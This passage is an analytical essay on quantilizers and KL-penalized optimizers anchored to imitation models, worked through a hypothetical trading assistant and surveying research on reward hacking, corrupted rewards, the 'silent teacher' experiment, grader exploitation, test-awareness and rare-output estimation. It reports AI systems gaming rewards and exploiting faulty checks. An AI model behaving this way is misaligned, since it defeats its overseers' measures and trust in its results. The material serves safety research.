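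Finlayson and colleagues prove a limit of the same form. If a model never understates a word's log-probability by more than δ, it overstates any word's probability by at most 1 − exp(−δ). For example, a model that gives each word at least 99% of its true probability can overstate any word's probability by at most 0.01. They use this to explain why discarding words below some probability threshold improves the text, since every word above the threshold must be one that a person might use.

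The same cut would help a quantilizer less. If the designers discard every order to which M gives less than 1%, at most 100 orders survive. Each survivor has at least 1% probability, so the top 1% contains only the highest-scoring one. The assistant then becomes a maximizer over a short list. The cut also removes clever orders that fewer than one in a hundred traders would think of.

The reversed KL divergence, KL(M||H), is infinite if M gives any probability to something humans never do. Training on human records doesn't make it small, and Cohen and colleagues use a simple example to show that a small KL(H||M) doesn't guarantee a small KL(M||H). Suppose a human never presses a button, an imitator presses it very rarely, and an optimizer copies the imitator exactly. The human and the optimizer are both close to the imitator, but the divergence from the optimizer to the human is infinite.

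If traders do wreck the market once in 100,000 decisions, both directions are finite and can be compared:

| Measure of distance between M and H | Most that M can give wrecking orders if the measure is 0.01 | Value needed to hold M to 2 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |
| KL(H\|\|M) | 1 in 100 | 0.000003 nats |
| KL(M\|\|H) | 1 in 440 | 0.000004 nats |

A reversed divergence of 0.01 is a stricter limit, but it would still allow wrecks about 23% of the time at q = 1/100. To protect against an event this rare, any of the three measures has to be thousands of times smaller.

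### Long outputs

An order to buy shares is short, but a plan or a trading program might run to 1,000 tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model produces one at a time. The KL divergence of a whole output is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small mismatches add up over a long output.

If the certificate limits the error to 0.01 nats for the whole output, e can be as high as about 0.01. If it limits the error to 0.01 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, and M could give up to 99.995% of its probability to outputs that no human would write. To certify an e of at most 1 in 100,000 over the same length, the designers would need to limit the error to about a hundred-millionth of a nat per token.

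More training data reduces the imitator's error, but longer outputs need more of it. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has only one number to learn. For any learning method of the usual kind, there is some data source for which the KL divergence is at least the output length divided by four times the number of training examples, with probability at least 1/4. For 1,000-token outputs, this lower bound doesn't fall to 0.00001 nats until there are 25 million examples. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues also found that whole-output KL grew in proportion to length.

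These are limits on what a given KL can certify, not estimates of how often M really errs, and the gap may be huge. Suppose traders write "buy" and "purchase" equally often, but M writes "buy" 43% of the time. That difference alone adds about 0.01 nats, so a thousand independent choices like it would add about 10 nats without making M any more dangerous. Because KL doesn't distinguish harmless errors from ruinous ones, the certificate has to allow for the worst case, in which the whole divergence comes from ruinous plans.

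The risk also depends on how the error is spread across situations. An average of 0.01 nats per decision could mean perfect imitation in 99 situations out of 100 and an error of one nat in the last, where up to 63% of M's probability could then be on ruinous orders. At q = 1/100, the assistant might wreck the market every time in that one situation. The same average does more damage when spread evenly, since an error of 0.01 nats everywhere could let ruinous orders fill nearly the whole top 1% in every situation. But a concentrated error may fall in an unfamiliar situation where the most is at stake.

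### What the training loss leaves out

The designers can't determine the KL divergence from the training loss alone. That loss is the cross-entropy, which is KL(H||M) plus the entropy of H, a measure of how unpredictable the humans are. If M's loss is 2 nats per order, the traders' entropy might be 1.99 and the divergence 0.01, or the entropy might be 1.5 and the divergence 0.5. Chen and colleagues note that KL can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the unknown probabilities behind the data. The loss is an upper limit on the divergence, but a loss of 2 nats guarantees only that e is below 0.86.

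Comparing two imitators is easier because the traders' entropy is the same for both, so the difference in loss is the difference in KL. Designers can tell whether a new M is closer to the traders than the old one without knowing how far either is from them.

A low loss is better evidence that M will be useful than that it will be safe. Chen and colleagues define a coverage profile, the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least N times likelier under the true distribution than under the model. They prove that best-of-N succeeds only if this probability is small, and that ordinary training can keep it small without it growing with response length as KL does. But coverage concerns the ratio H/M, and safety depends on M/H. Suppose M copies the traders half the time and proposes a disaster the other half. It gives every order at least half the probability the traders do, so its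 coverage is perfect for any N above 2 despite the disastrous proposals.

### Where models put the extra probability

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) offers some evidence about where real errors fall. It suggests treating a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a thin, nearly uniform layer of probability over all words. Training encourages such a layer by severely penalizing a model that rules out a word that then appears. If at each step the layer puts 0.1% probability on words no person would use there, about 63% of 1,000-word outputs contain at least one such word.

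Most of those outputs would be odd or garbled, and a sensible U would score them badly. If so, M's total error is large but e may be tiny. However, a stray word can also affect what the model writes next. Hewitt and colleagues show that a simple model with such a layer produces nonsense after its first stray word, because the resulting context never appeared in its training data. A more capable model might continue fluently from an unfamiliar context, but its training data would not show what a human would do there.

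LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured the errors directly. They trained one language model on web text and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could calculate the true probability of any sentence exactly. They then trained other models on a million sentences of that language and compared those models' probabilities with the true ones.

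The new models gave too little probability to genuine sentences, especially rare ones. To find which sequences received too much probability instead, LeBrun and colleagues repeatedly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in genuine sentences. A model trained on 30 million sentences gave too much probability to the more heavily altered versions. Training on more data made the models underestimate genuine sentences less, but the improvement levelled off.

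In these tests, M/H was above 1 for things the source would hardly ever produce, which is the direction of error that matters for safety. But the models were only the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and they were tested on damaged sentences rather than profitable crimes. The understatement was also worse when the artificial language was more predictable. If that held for human decisions, it would be bad for quantilizers, because the people whom designers trust with dangerous choices should be predictable about them. The same method could test a trading imitator by using a model in place of the traders, but it would measure only how well M copies that model.

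### The same threshold when the score is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) contains a close parallel to the comparison of e with q. It considers an agent that learns from rewards, some of which are false. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. These errors are in the score and M's are in the proposals, but both are counted the same way.

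Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. In the worst case, every corrupt state is above the threshold and has a true reward of zero. The agent's chance of picking a corrupt state is then the number of corrupt states divided by the number of states above the threshold. If there are at least as many corrupt states as states above the threshold, the guarantee is empty. This is the condition e ≥ q when every state is equally likely in the base distribution.

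Below that point the guarantee can be strong. Everitt and colleagues measure regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true reward function, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a fraction f of states is corrupt, the best threshold gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √f)². For f = 0.1% that is about 0.06. The agent selects from at least the top 3.2% of states, so at most 3.2% of its selection is corrupt, and it loses about as much again by accepting rewards slightly below the maximum. Under the same conditions, regret can be close to 1 for an agent that maximizes observed reward, or for one that tries to infer the true reward and maximize that.

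The result relies on good states being plentiful. Everitt and colleagues assume, for example, that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least one half. They also assume that the agent can stay in any state and never gets trapped. For the trading assistant, the matching assumption is that M proposes enough good, human-like orders to fill most of the top fraction. In the Sudoku case, M proposed too few good candidates, so even a very small e would be too much. Everitt and colleagues have a second theorem that drops the requirement to stay in one state, but its guarantee may be much weaker.

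Another experiment put the agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles, depending on the run, were worth 0.9. A standard Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. A quantilizing agent that picked evenly among the false tile and the goals would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. With the lowest threshold, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.38, 0.59 and 0.74. With one goal and higher thresholds, it averaged only 0.13 and 0.05, far below the predicted 0.45.

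Measuring regret on a scale from 0 to 1 also makes corruption look less harmful than it would be for a trader. On that scale, an agent in a corrupt state gets no reward at worst, so landing in one 3% of the time reduces the reward by about 3%. But a wrecked market can cost thousands of times what a good order earns, so a 3% chance of that per decision would be ruinous.

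## What happens when an optimizer is held close to a Bayesian imitator

The calculations so far treated e, the probability that M gives to harmful, high-scoring actions, as a number the designers would have to find out. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that e doesn't shrink to zero as imitators improve, even for an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power. The paper dates from 2024 and was published in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. It is the most developed case that optimizing on top of an imitator means exploiting its errors.

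The optimizer in the paper has a different anchor from a quantilizer's. Developers first train a language model to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward, and subtract a penalty for straying from the original predictive model, which serves as M. The penalty is the KL divergence from the optimizer to M. It is large if the optimizer often does something that M rarely does, and infinite if the optimizer does something that M never does. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as optimizers with this anchor. That is no longer a safe generalization, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the penalty.

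An optimizer that makes an outcome certain must have a KL divergence from M of at least ln(1/p) nats, where p is the outcome's probability under M. If p is 1/100, that is 4.6 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 diverges from its base distribution by at most the same 4.6 nats, so a result about limits on KL divergence has some bearing on quantilizers.

Other measures of closeness can do worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit the total variation distance instead, only the highest-scoring available actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. The trading assistant could shift as much probability as the limit allows to the most profitable order, even if no trader would ever place it.

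### How a Bayesian imitator learns

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the humans behave, each with a weight. Whenever a human acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

Suppose that under one hypothesis traders never make a huge, sudden sale when prices fall, and under another they make one 10% of the time. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, M gives such a sale a probability of 5%. After 100 price falls without one, that probability drops to about 1 in 380,000. A hypothesis loses weight quickly when its predictions differ from what happens.

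The theorem's imitator has a far longer list because it uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized learning method from the 1960s. This method considers every computer program that makes predictions and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can run it exactly, but it is a standard model of a learner that rules out no computable pattern in advance. Cohen and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that neural networks generalize well because they approximate the same preference for short programs.

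### Close to the imitator, infinitely far from the human

In the example of the human who never presses a button, an optimizer that copies M has infinite divergence from the human, although both are close to M. If M presses the button with probability 0.005, the divergence from the human to M is only 0.005 nats, which developers would regard as excellent training. But an optimizer allowed to diverge from M by 5.3 nats could press the button every time.

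This shows only that the problem can occur. If the human had a million chances to press the button and never did, a Bayesian imitator would assign a tiny probability to pressing it. The theorem deals with situations where the records can't lower the probability that far.

### A switch that the records can't rule out

Suppose that after years of recorded trading, the market does something new, such as closing above a certain round number. For any program that predicts the traders well, we can write a second program that makes the same predictions until the market first closes above that number, and from then on predicts that the traders will follow whatever plan has the highest U.

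The second program is longer because it must also describe the event, the proxy utility and a method of searching for plans. If it is L bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^−L times that of the first program. The two programs made identical predictions about everything in the records, so the evidence has not changed the ratio of their weights.

The same construction works for every program on the list. The weights of the originals add up to 1, so the weights of the altered programs add up to more than 2^−L. All the altered programs predict the same reward-seeking policy, and M therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−L times the probability that this policy gives it. An optimizer can adopt the policy outright at a cost of at most L × ln 2, or 0.69 × L nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where its proof multiplies, which makes the limit in nats about twice as loose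 as it needs to be.)

Stated in full, the theorem covers any score below the best one achievable. After a simple unprecedented event, some policy beats that score and stays within the KL limit. L has four parts:

- the length of the shortest description of the event;
- the length of the shortest description of U;
- a fixed amount for the search procedure, which Cohen and colleagues expect to be small;
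- the length of a number that tells the search when a plan is good enough to stop.

The last part depends on the target score, so choosing a slightly lower target can sometimes shorten it.

None of these depends on how long the policy will run, because the switch counts against the budget only once, however many orders follow. An optimizer that can wait can also copy M, which uses none of the budget, until a suitable event arrives, and then use the whole budget.

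The theorem doesn't show that the reward-seeking policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from earlier papers, including their own, which argue that the surest way to get near-maximal reward is often to take control of whatever provides it. The trading assistant could do harm without taking such control if the most profitable plans included orders that wreck the market.

### Why more data barely helps

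Experience doesn't solve the problem, even though the traders have lived through thousands of market firsts without turning into single-minded profit-seekers, and a sensible learner should expect them to get through the next one the same way. The records lower the weight M gives to every program that had the traders switch at an event that has already happened. But a program that has them switch at the next first agrees with every record, so its weight relative to the original can't fall. Experience raises L only by making the next event harder to single out.

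In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the simplest unprecedented event of a person's last month takes slightly longer to describe than the simplest one of their second month of life. They prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T", because some later step always has a very short description. If a developer collected more records, the safe KL budget would rise by 0.69 nats for each bit added to that length.

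The result is less alarming over the time a trading assistant would actually operate, because some of the steps with very short descriptions, such as step 10^100, lie far beyond anything it will reach. How much the result matters in practice depends on how often simple new events occur soon. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still keep encountering road conditions that are not in them.

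### Does the theorem apply to anything real?

The learner in the theorem is an ideal that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal version of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry people who are making learners more careful and open-minded. That is a fair reason for concern, but we can't use it to estimate the probability that a real system assigns to the reward-seeking policy. A trained network might assign much less than 2^−L if it can't represent a trader who plans that well. It might also assign much more if it was trained on general human text, which includes many stories about characters who behave well until they get their chance.

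The result also shows only that such a policy fits within the budget, not that training will find it. This limitation matters less for a very capable optimizer. If the budget is at least 0.69 × L nats, the best policy within it must score at least as well as the one in the proof, so an ideal optimizer would get a near-maximal score, whether or not it used that policy. Today's methods are far from ideal, and an agent that learns by trial and error can't practise for an event that has never happened. It would have to plan for the event or generalize from something similar.

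### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model close to the state of the art at the time. The base version, trained only to predict text, played a student in a conversation and served as M for a teacher. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the teacher's lines. The reward was a small sentiment model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

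They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it didn't work. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation. The budget rose from zero to its full value over the first half of training. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

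The agents drifted into silence. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty lines use very few tokens, so a silent conversation collects many of these rewards. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. Most of their divergence from Mixtral came in the first few lines. Once a transcript contains several empty lines, Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. The 10-nat budget was too small for single spacing or reliable silence, but the agents still used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

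Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agents v. Mixtral | 11.3 v. 88.7 | 4.0 v. 96.0 |
| 10-nat agents v. Mixtral | 15.3 v. 84.7 | 29.0 v. 71.0 |
| 20-nat agents v. 10-nat agents | 17.7 v. 82.3 | 14.3 v. 85.7 |

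The margins of error range from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points, so more optimization clearly made the teacher worse and simpler.

The agents also trained on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Developers who watch only the average per token would have mistaken this for an improvement. One reader of the LessWrong post about the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The reader suggested also checking that a high-level summary of the output looks normal, a check that a wholly silent lesson would probably fail.

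Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents exploited an error in Mixtral rather than something that people really do. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a behaviour that an agent always shows within a budget of 10 nats must have a probability of at least 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral. They find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the source of the data while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral, which imitates that source.

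The argument is rough. The 10-nat agents were not always silent, and for an agent that fell silent in only half its conversations, the same conclusion would require the behaviour to be rarer than about 1 in 2 billion. Cohen and colleagues also estimated the behaviour's rate from common sense, without searching the data for it.

The experiment also did not test the most worrying part of the theorem. Silence is a simple policy that probably earns the highest reward, but that isn't why it is simple, so the result does not confirm that a real imitator gives much weight to reward-seeking as such. The experiment also included no unprecedented event, and the only harm was a teacher who would seem condescending. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure. They did show that optimization can push a real imitator into a simple,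 inhuman pattern, and that continuing the pattern once it starts requires little further divergence from the imitator.

### Tests from 2026

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested KL penalties on a small language model trained on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, the model cheated up to half the time. A stronger penalty reduced the cheating, but mainly by preventing the model from changing at all. Its accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its accuracy before this training.

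*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a similar problem in tasks where a penalty kept the agent close to a policy already known to be safe. Across 10 runs and two measures of distance, often no penalty strength both stopped the agent from exploiting its reward and let it improve as much as it should. An imitator's errors can't explain this, because there was no imitator. A good policy may lie as far from the safe one as a bad policy does. Failures of KL penalties in general are therefore weak evidence that an imitator's errors are the cause.

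Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) come closer to the issue in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a language model on human demonstrations and then rewarded it for passing automatic checks, one of which was deliberately faulty. The model learned to exploit the faulty check. They then added a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell human answers from machine ones, and rewarded the first model for passing the check with answers that looked human. On the task with the faulty check, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with little exploitation. They also found that a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model was generally less effective than the discriminator at keeping outputs diverse and structurally similar to human ones.

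A KL penalty compares the optimizer with an imitator, while a discriminator compares it with samples from humans. But a discriminator learns from differences that are common enough to show up in training, and an order that the assistant places once in 100,000 decisions might never appear there.

### What the proof implies for a quantilizer

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization as a closely related approach but don't analyse it. The argument below is a new inference from their proof. It applies most directly to a quantilizer that draws whole courses of action, such as all the orders for the coming year, from M after an unprecedented event and then ranks them.

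The proof gives the reward-seeking policy at least 2^−L of M's probability. If that policy is harmful and outscores everything else, this probability is part of e, and the threshold at which e reaches q applies to it. Once q falls to 2^−L, the reward-seeking policy can fill the selection, and the quantilizer does what a maximizer would do. For larger q, this route accounts for about 2^−L/q of what the quantilizer selects. (M may give harmful plans more probability for other reasons.)

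A quantilizer and an optimizer with a KL budget both raise the probability of high-scoring actions, but they differ in how much. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so two actions with the same score keep the proportions they had under M. The same is true within a quantilizer's top fraction, so neither rule distinguishes an imitator's error from a rare human idea that scores equally well. But the factor under a KL penalty grows exponentially with the score, while a quantilizer's factor never exceeds 1/q.

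The next table compares a quantilizer at q = 1/100 with an optimizer that has the equivalent KL budget of 4.6 nats, assuming that M gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of exactly 2^−L.

| Extra length L | Share of M | Most often a quantilizer can choose it | Most often the KL budget allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 75% |
| 20 bits | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
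| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^28 | 7% |
| 1,000 bits | 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 10^299 | 0.7% |

A KL budget limits the average divergence from the imitator. At L = 1,000, following the reward-seeking policy uses 693 nats, but doing so once in 150 times uses only about 4.6 nats on average. A quantilizer's limit applies to each course of action separately, so staying close to the imitator elsewhere doesn't let it choose a very improbable plan more often.

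The last column shows what the budget allows, which an optimizer might not choose. The theorem assumes a score between 0 and 1, so a chance of 1 in 150 adds less than 0.007 to the expected score, and the optimizer may gain more by using its budget another way. If the score has no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous score can raise the expected score more than anything else. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies this case and finds that an optimizer can get very high reward at low KL without becoming any more useful. Extreme errors in the score cause this failure, which can occur even if M is perfect.

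So the theorem is a much smaller threat to a quantilizer than to an optimizer with a KL budget, unless L is small. If L were 800 bits, the size of a 100-character program, nobody could run a quantilizer with a q low enough for this route to matter. But L counts only what must be added to a hypothesis that M already has. A good model of traders probably already includes a planner and the idea of profit, so the addition might be little more than "from now on, nothing else counts". L could then be a few dozen bits, and it could fall as imitators get better at modelling people as planners. Nobody has measured L for a real imitator.

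The silent teacher gives a hint about L for one simple policy, staying silent. If the 20-nat agents were always silent, Mixtral must have given silent conversations a probability of at least 1 in 485 million, which corresponds to an L of about 29 bits. If the true probability is near that minimum, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 that chose among whole conversations would choose a silent one only about once in 5 million times.

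Quantilizing each order separately gives much less protection if M treats the assistant's past orders as evidence about the traders. A language model does something similar when it continues its own earlier output. Suppose ordinary traders would place a certain order 1% of the time, the reward-seeking hypothesis predicts that order with certainty, and the order has the highest score. The order fills the top 1%, so the assistant places it, and M's odds on the reward-seeking hypothesis rise a hundredfold. At L = 100, 16 such orders in a row make that hypothesis the most likely. M then proposes reward-seeking orders even without selection, and a selection limit of 100 per order no longer restrains the assistant. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* avoids this problem because it updates its weights only on actions the human chose.

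### Removing the probability before selecting

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the optimizer to that same imitator, if someone finds a practical way to compute it. As long as the imitator's candidate policies include the true human policy, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do, so a KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the humans.

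*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that runs on existing models. It uses several models, s of which are safe, without needing to know which ones. It draws an output from one model at random and is likely to accept it only if enough of the other models also assign it a high probability. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

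Kalai and colleagues tried this with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. With R = 1 it returned no picture 37% of the time, and with R = 4 it always returned one. Long texts are harder, because two harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same page, and the overlap between them can shrink exponentially with length.

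Requiring the models to agree also removes only the errors they don't share. If several open-minded imitators learn from the same trading records, each may assign a probability of about 2^−L to the traders becoming reward-seekers after the next unprecedented market event, and the consensus will keep that probability. Cohen and colleagues are similarly reluctant to recommend a group of models where a catastrophe is possible, unless someone can argue convincingly that the group covers every explanation of the humans' behaviour that matters.

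## The reply that mild selection still limits the damage

Defenders of quantilizers can grant that imitators make errors and that selection favours some of those errors, and still argue that mild selection keeps the damage small. The cap of 1/q holds for any base distribution, so an assistant that samples M at q = 1/100 does harm at most 100 times as often as M would on its own. The designers therefore only have to show that M rarely proposes anything harmful, which they can check by inspecting a sample of its proposals. They don't have to show that M is close to the traders, which would take a KL divergence far smaller than anyone can certify.

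This argument is good because it replaces an assumption about human likeness with something designers can measure. Its value depends on how well they can measure it and on whether selection mild enough to be safe is still useful.

### Counting harmful proposals

Suppose the designers want fewer than 1% of the assistant's orders to be harmful, with q = 1/100. Then e must be below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of this, they would need to draw about 30,000 proposals from M and find none harmful, because an M right at the limit would produce that many harmless proposals in a row only 5% of the time. If they found one harmful proposal, they would need about 47,000 proposals in total with no second harmful one.

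The designers could instead run the whole assistant 300 times as best-of-100 and judge only the 300 winners that U picks from M's 30,000 proposals. If none of the 300 is harmful, they can be 95% confident that the assistant does harm less than 1% of the time. But this result covers only the U and N tested, while finding no harmful proposals among all 30,000 would cover any U, including a badly designed one.

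A 1% chance of harm might be tolerable for a system that drafts emails, but not for one that could wreck a market. If the trading assistant places 1,000 orders and the designers want at most a 1% chance of wrecking the market over the whole run, e must be below 1 in 10 million. To show that it is, they would need to observe about 30 million proposals, or 300,000 winners, all of them harmless.

### What the judge misses

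These figures assume that the judge recognizes every harmful proposal. If the judge misses nine in ten, 30,000 clean samples show only that e is below 1 in 1,000, and the assistant could do harm 10% of the time. If the judge never recognizes some kind of harm, clean samples can't show that it is rare, however many there are. A human expert might not see that an order would set off automatic selling at other firms, since that depends on how those firms have set up their systems.

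Designers might also use an automatic judge as a filter, so that the quantilizer selects only from proposals that pass. This lowers e, but the harmful proposals that remain are the ones the judge wrongly accepts. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) finds that selecting for a high score can amplify such errors in a safety filter. If M proposes ruinous orders 1 time in 1,000 and the filter catches 90% of them, about 1 in 10,000 of the remaining proposals is ruinous. Selection at q = 1/100 can raise that to 1 in 100.

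### Whether the test resembles use

A test that finds no harm covers only situations like those tested, and small differences can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested, and estimated how often those models would give a harmful answer. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model had a 5 in a trillion chance of answering it harmfully. When the request was for "ways to belittle someone", the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000.

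At a selection factor of 100, harmful answers occur at most once in 2 billion times with the first wording and up to 15% of the time with the second. These figures come from chat models responding to harmful requests, so they don't estimate e for an imitator of careful traders. But they show that the rate of harm can differ by a factor of 300 million between two situations a person would consider the same.

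One remedy is to take the test situations from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations up to some point and has a new model write the next reply. The resulting forecasts of how often the model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. A trading firm could do the same with recorded market situations.

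The largest error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. From the replay, they predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2. If the predicted and real rates of a harmful order were the same as these, designers using q = 1/100 would expect harm at most 0.17% of the time, when the true ceiling was 3.5%. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. A replayed market would also differ from the real one, because it can't react to the assistant's orders.

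Another problem with artificial tests is that M may propose fewer reckless orders in a setting that looks like an exercise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. An imitator has no motive of its own to behave well in a test, but it predicts people, who may take more care when they know someone is checking.

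Designers who find no harm in a test may be tempted to alter it until some appears. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that its first tests of language models typically showed no unsanctioned behaviour and had to be changed to produce any. It warns that such changes undermine valid analysis of the behaviour. A quantilizer test altered in this way would show that M can propose a ruinous order, but not how often M does so in ordinary use.

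A replay of past markets can't include an event that has never happened. In the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the reward-seeking policy appears only after such an event. M could therefore pass any test on past markets and still give that policy a probability of 2^−L when something new happens in the market.

### Estimating rates too small to count

Estimating the probability of a rare output by counting how often it occurs may take millions of samples, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if an event's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no example of it. Counting then can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller.

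Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model produce a particular token. They found the true rates, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, by running about 4 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, samples them more heavily, and gives each one less weight to compensate. A second approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to values that never came up. It was less accurate, but it can work without any examples of the rare output. This would matter if M proposed a ruinous order only after a trigger that no search could find. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but only for single tokens, and a ruinous trading plan could be a thousand tokens long.

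In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that their own method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily. Designers choosing q should probably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, because an underestimate of e makes an unsafe q look safe.

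Angell and colleagues estimated rates for whole answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version writes an answer 50 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one fiftieth. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

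This works well only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If it makes crude frauds more common but not subtle market manipulation, the estimate may miss the manipulation. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully various methods reproduce a model's rare behaviours. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model and looked for behaviours that a simple text search could detect, such as swearing. The behaviours occurred at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. No method was faithful while using little compute. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, and training on real examples overtook them only after about a million.

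*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) takes another approach, expressing a small probability as a product of larger ones, each for a more severe event than the last. A one-in-a-million probability might be split into six steps of 1 in 10 each. This requires some measure of how close an output comes to the harm. Xun and colleagues note that most behaviours of interest have no such measure, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't.

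Designers can also extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer and found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

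Being off by a factor of ten is good for a forecast of a rare event, but it is a large error when setting q. If the designers estimate e at 1 in 10,000 and it is really 1 in 1,000, the ceiling on the probability of harm at q = 1/100 is 10% instead of 1%. They could allow for this by using q = 1/10, but then they would get much less selection.

### How much mild selection can buy

Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that quantilizers would probably be less competitive than bigger models trained for longer, because drawing N samples takes N times as much compute as drawing one but provides only about log N bits of selection. The next table roughly illustrates this trade-off, assuming the scores of M's proposals follow a bell curve.

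| Selection factor | Bits of selection | Average score selected, in standard deviations above M's average | Highest e that keeps harm to 1% | Harmless proposals needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.96 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.95 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

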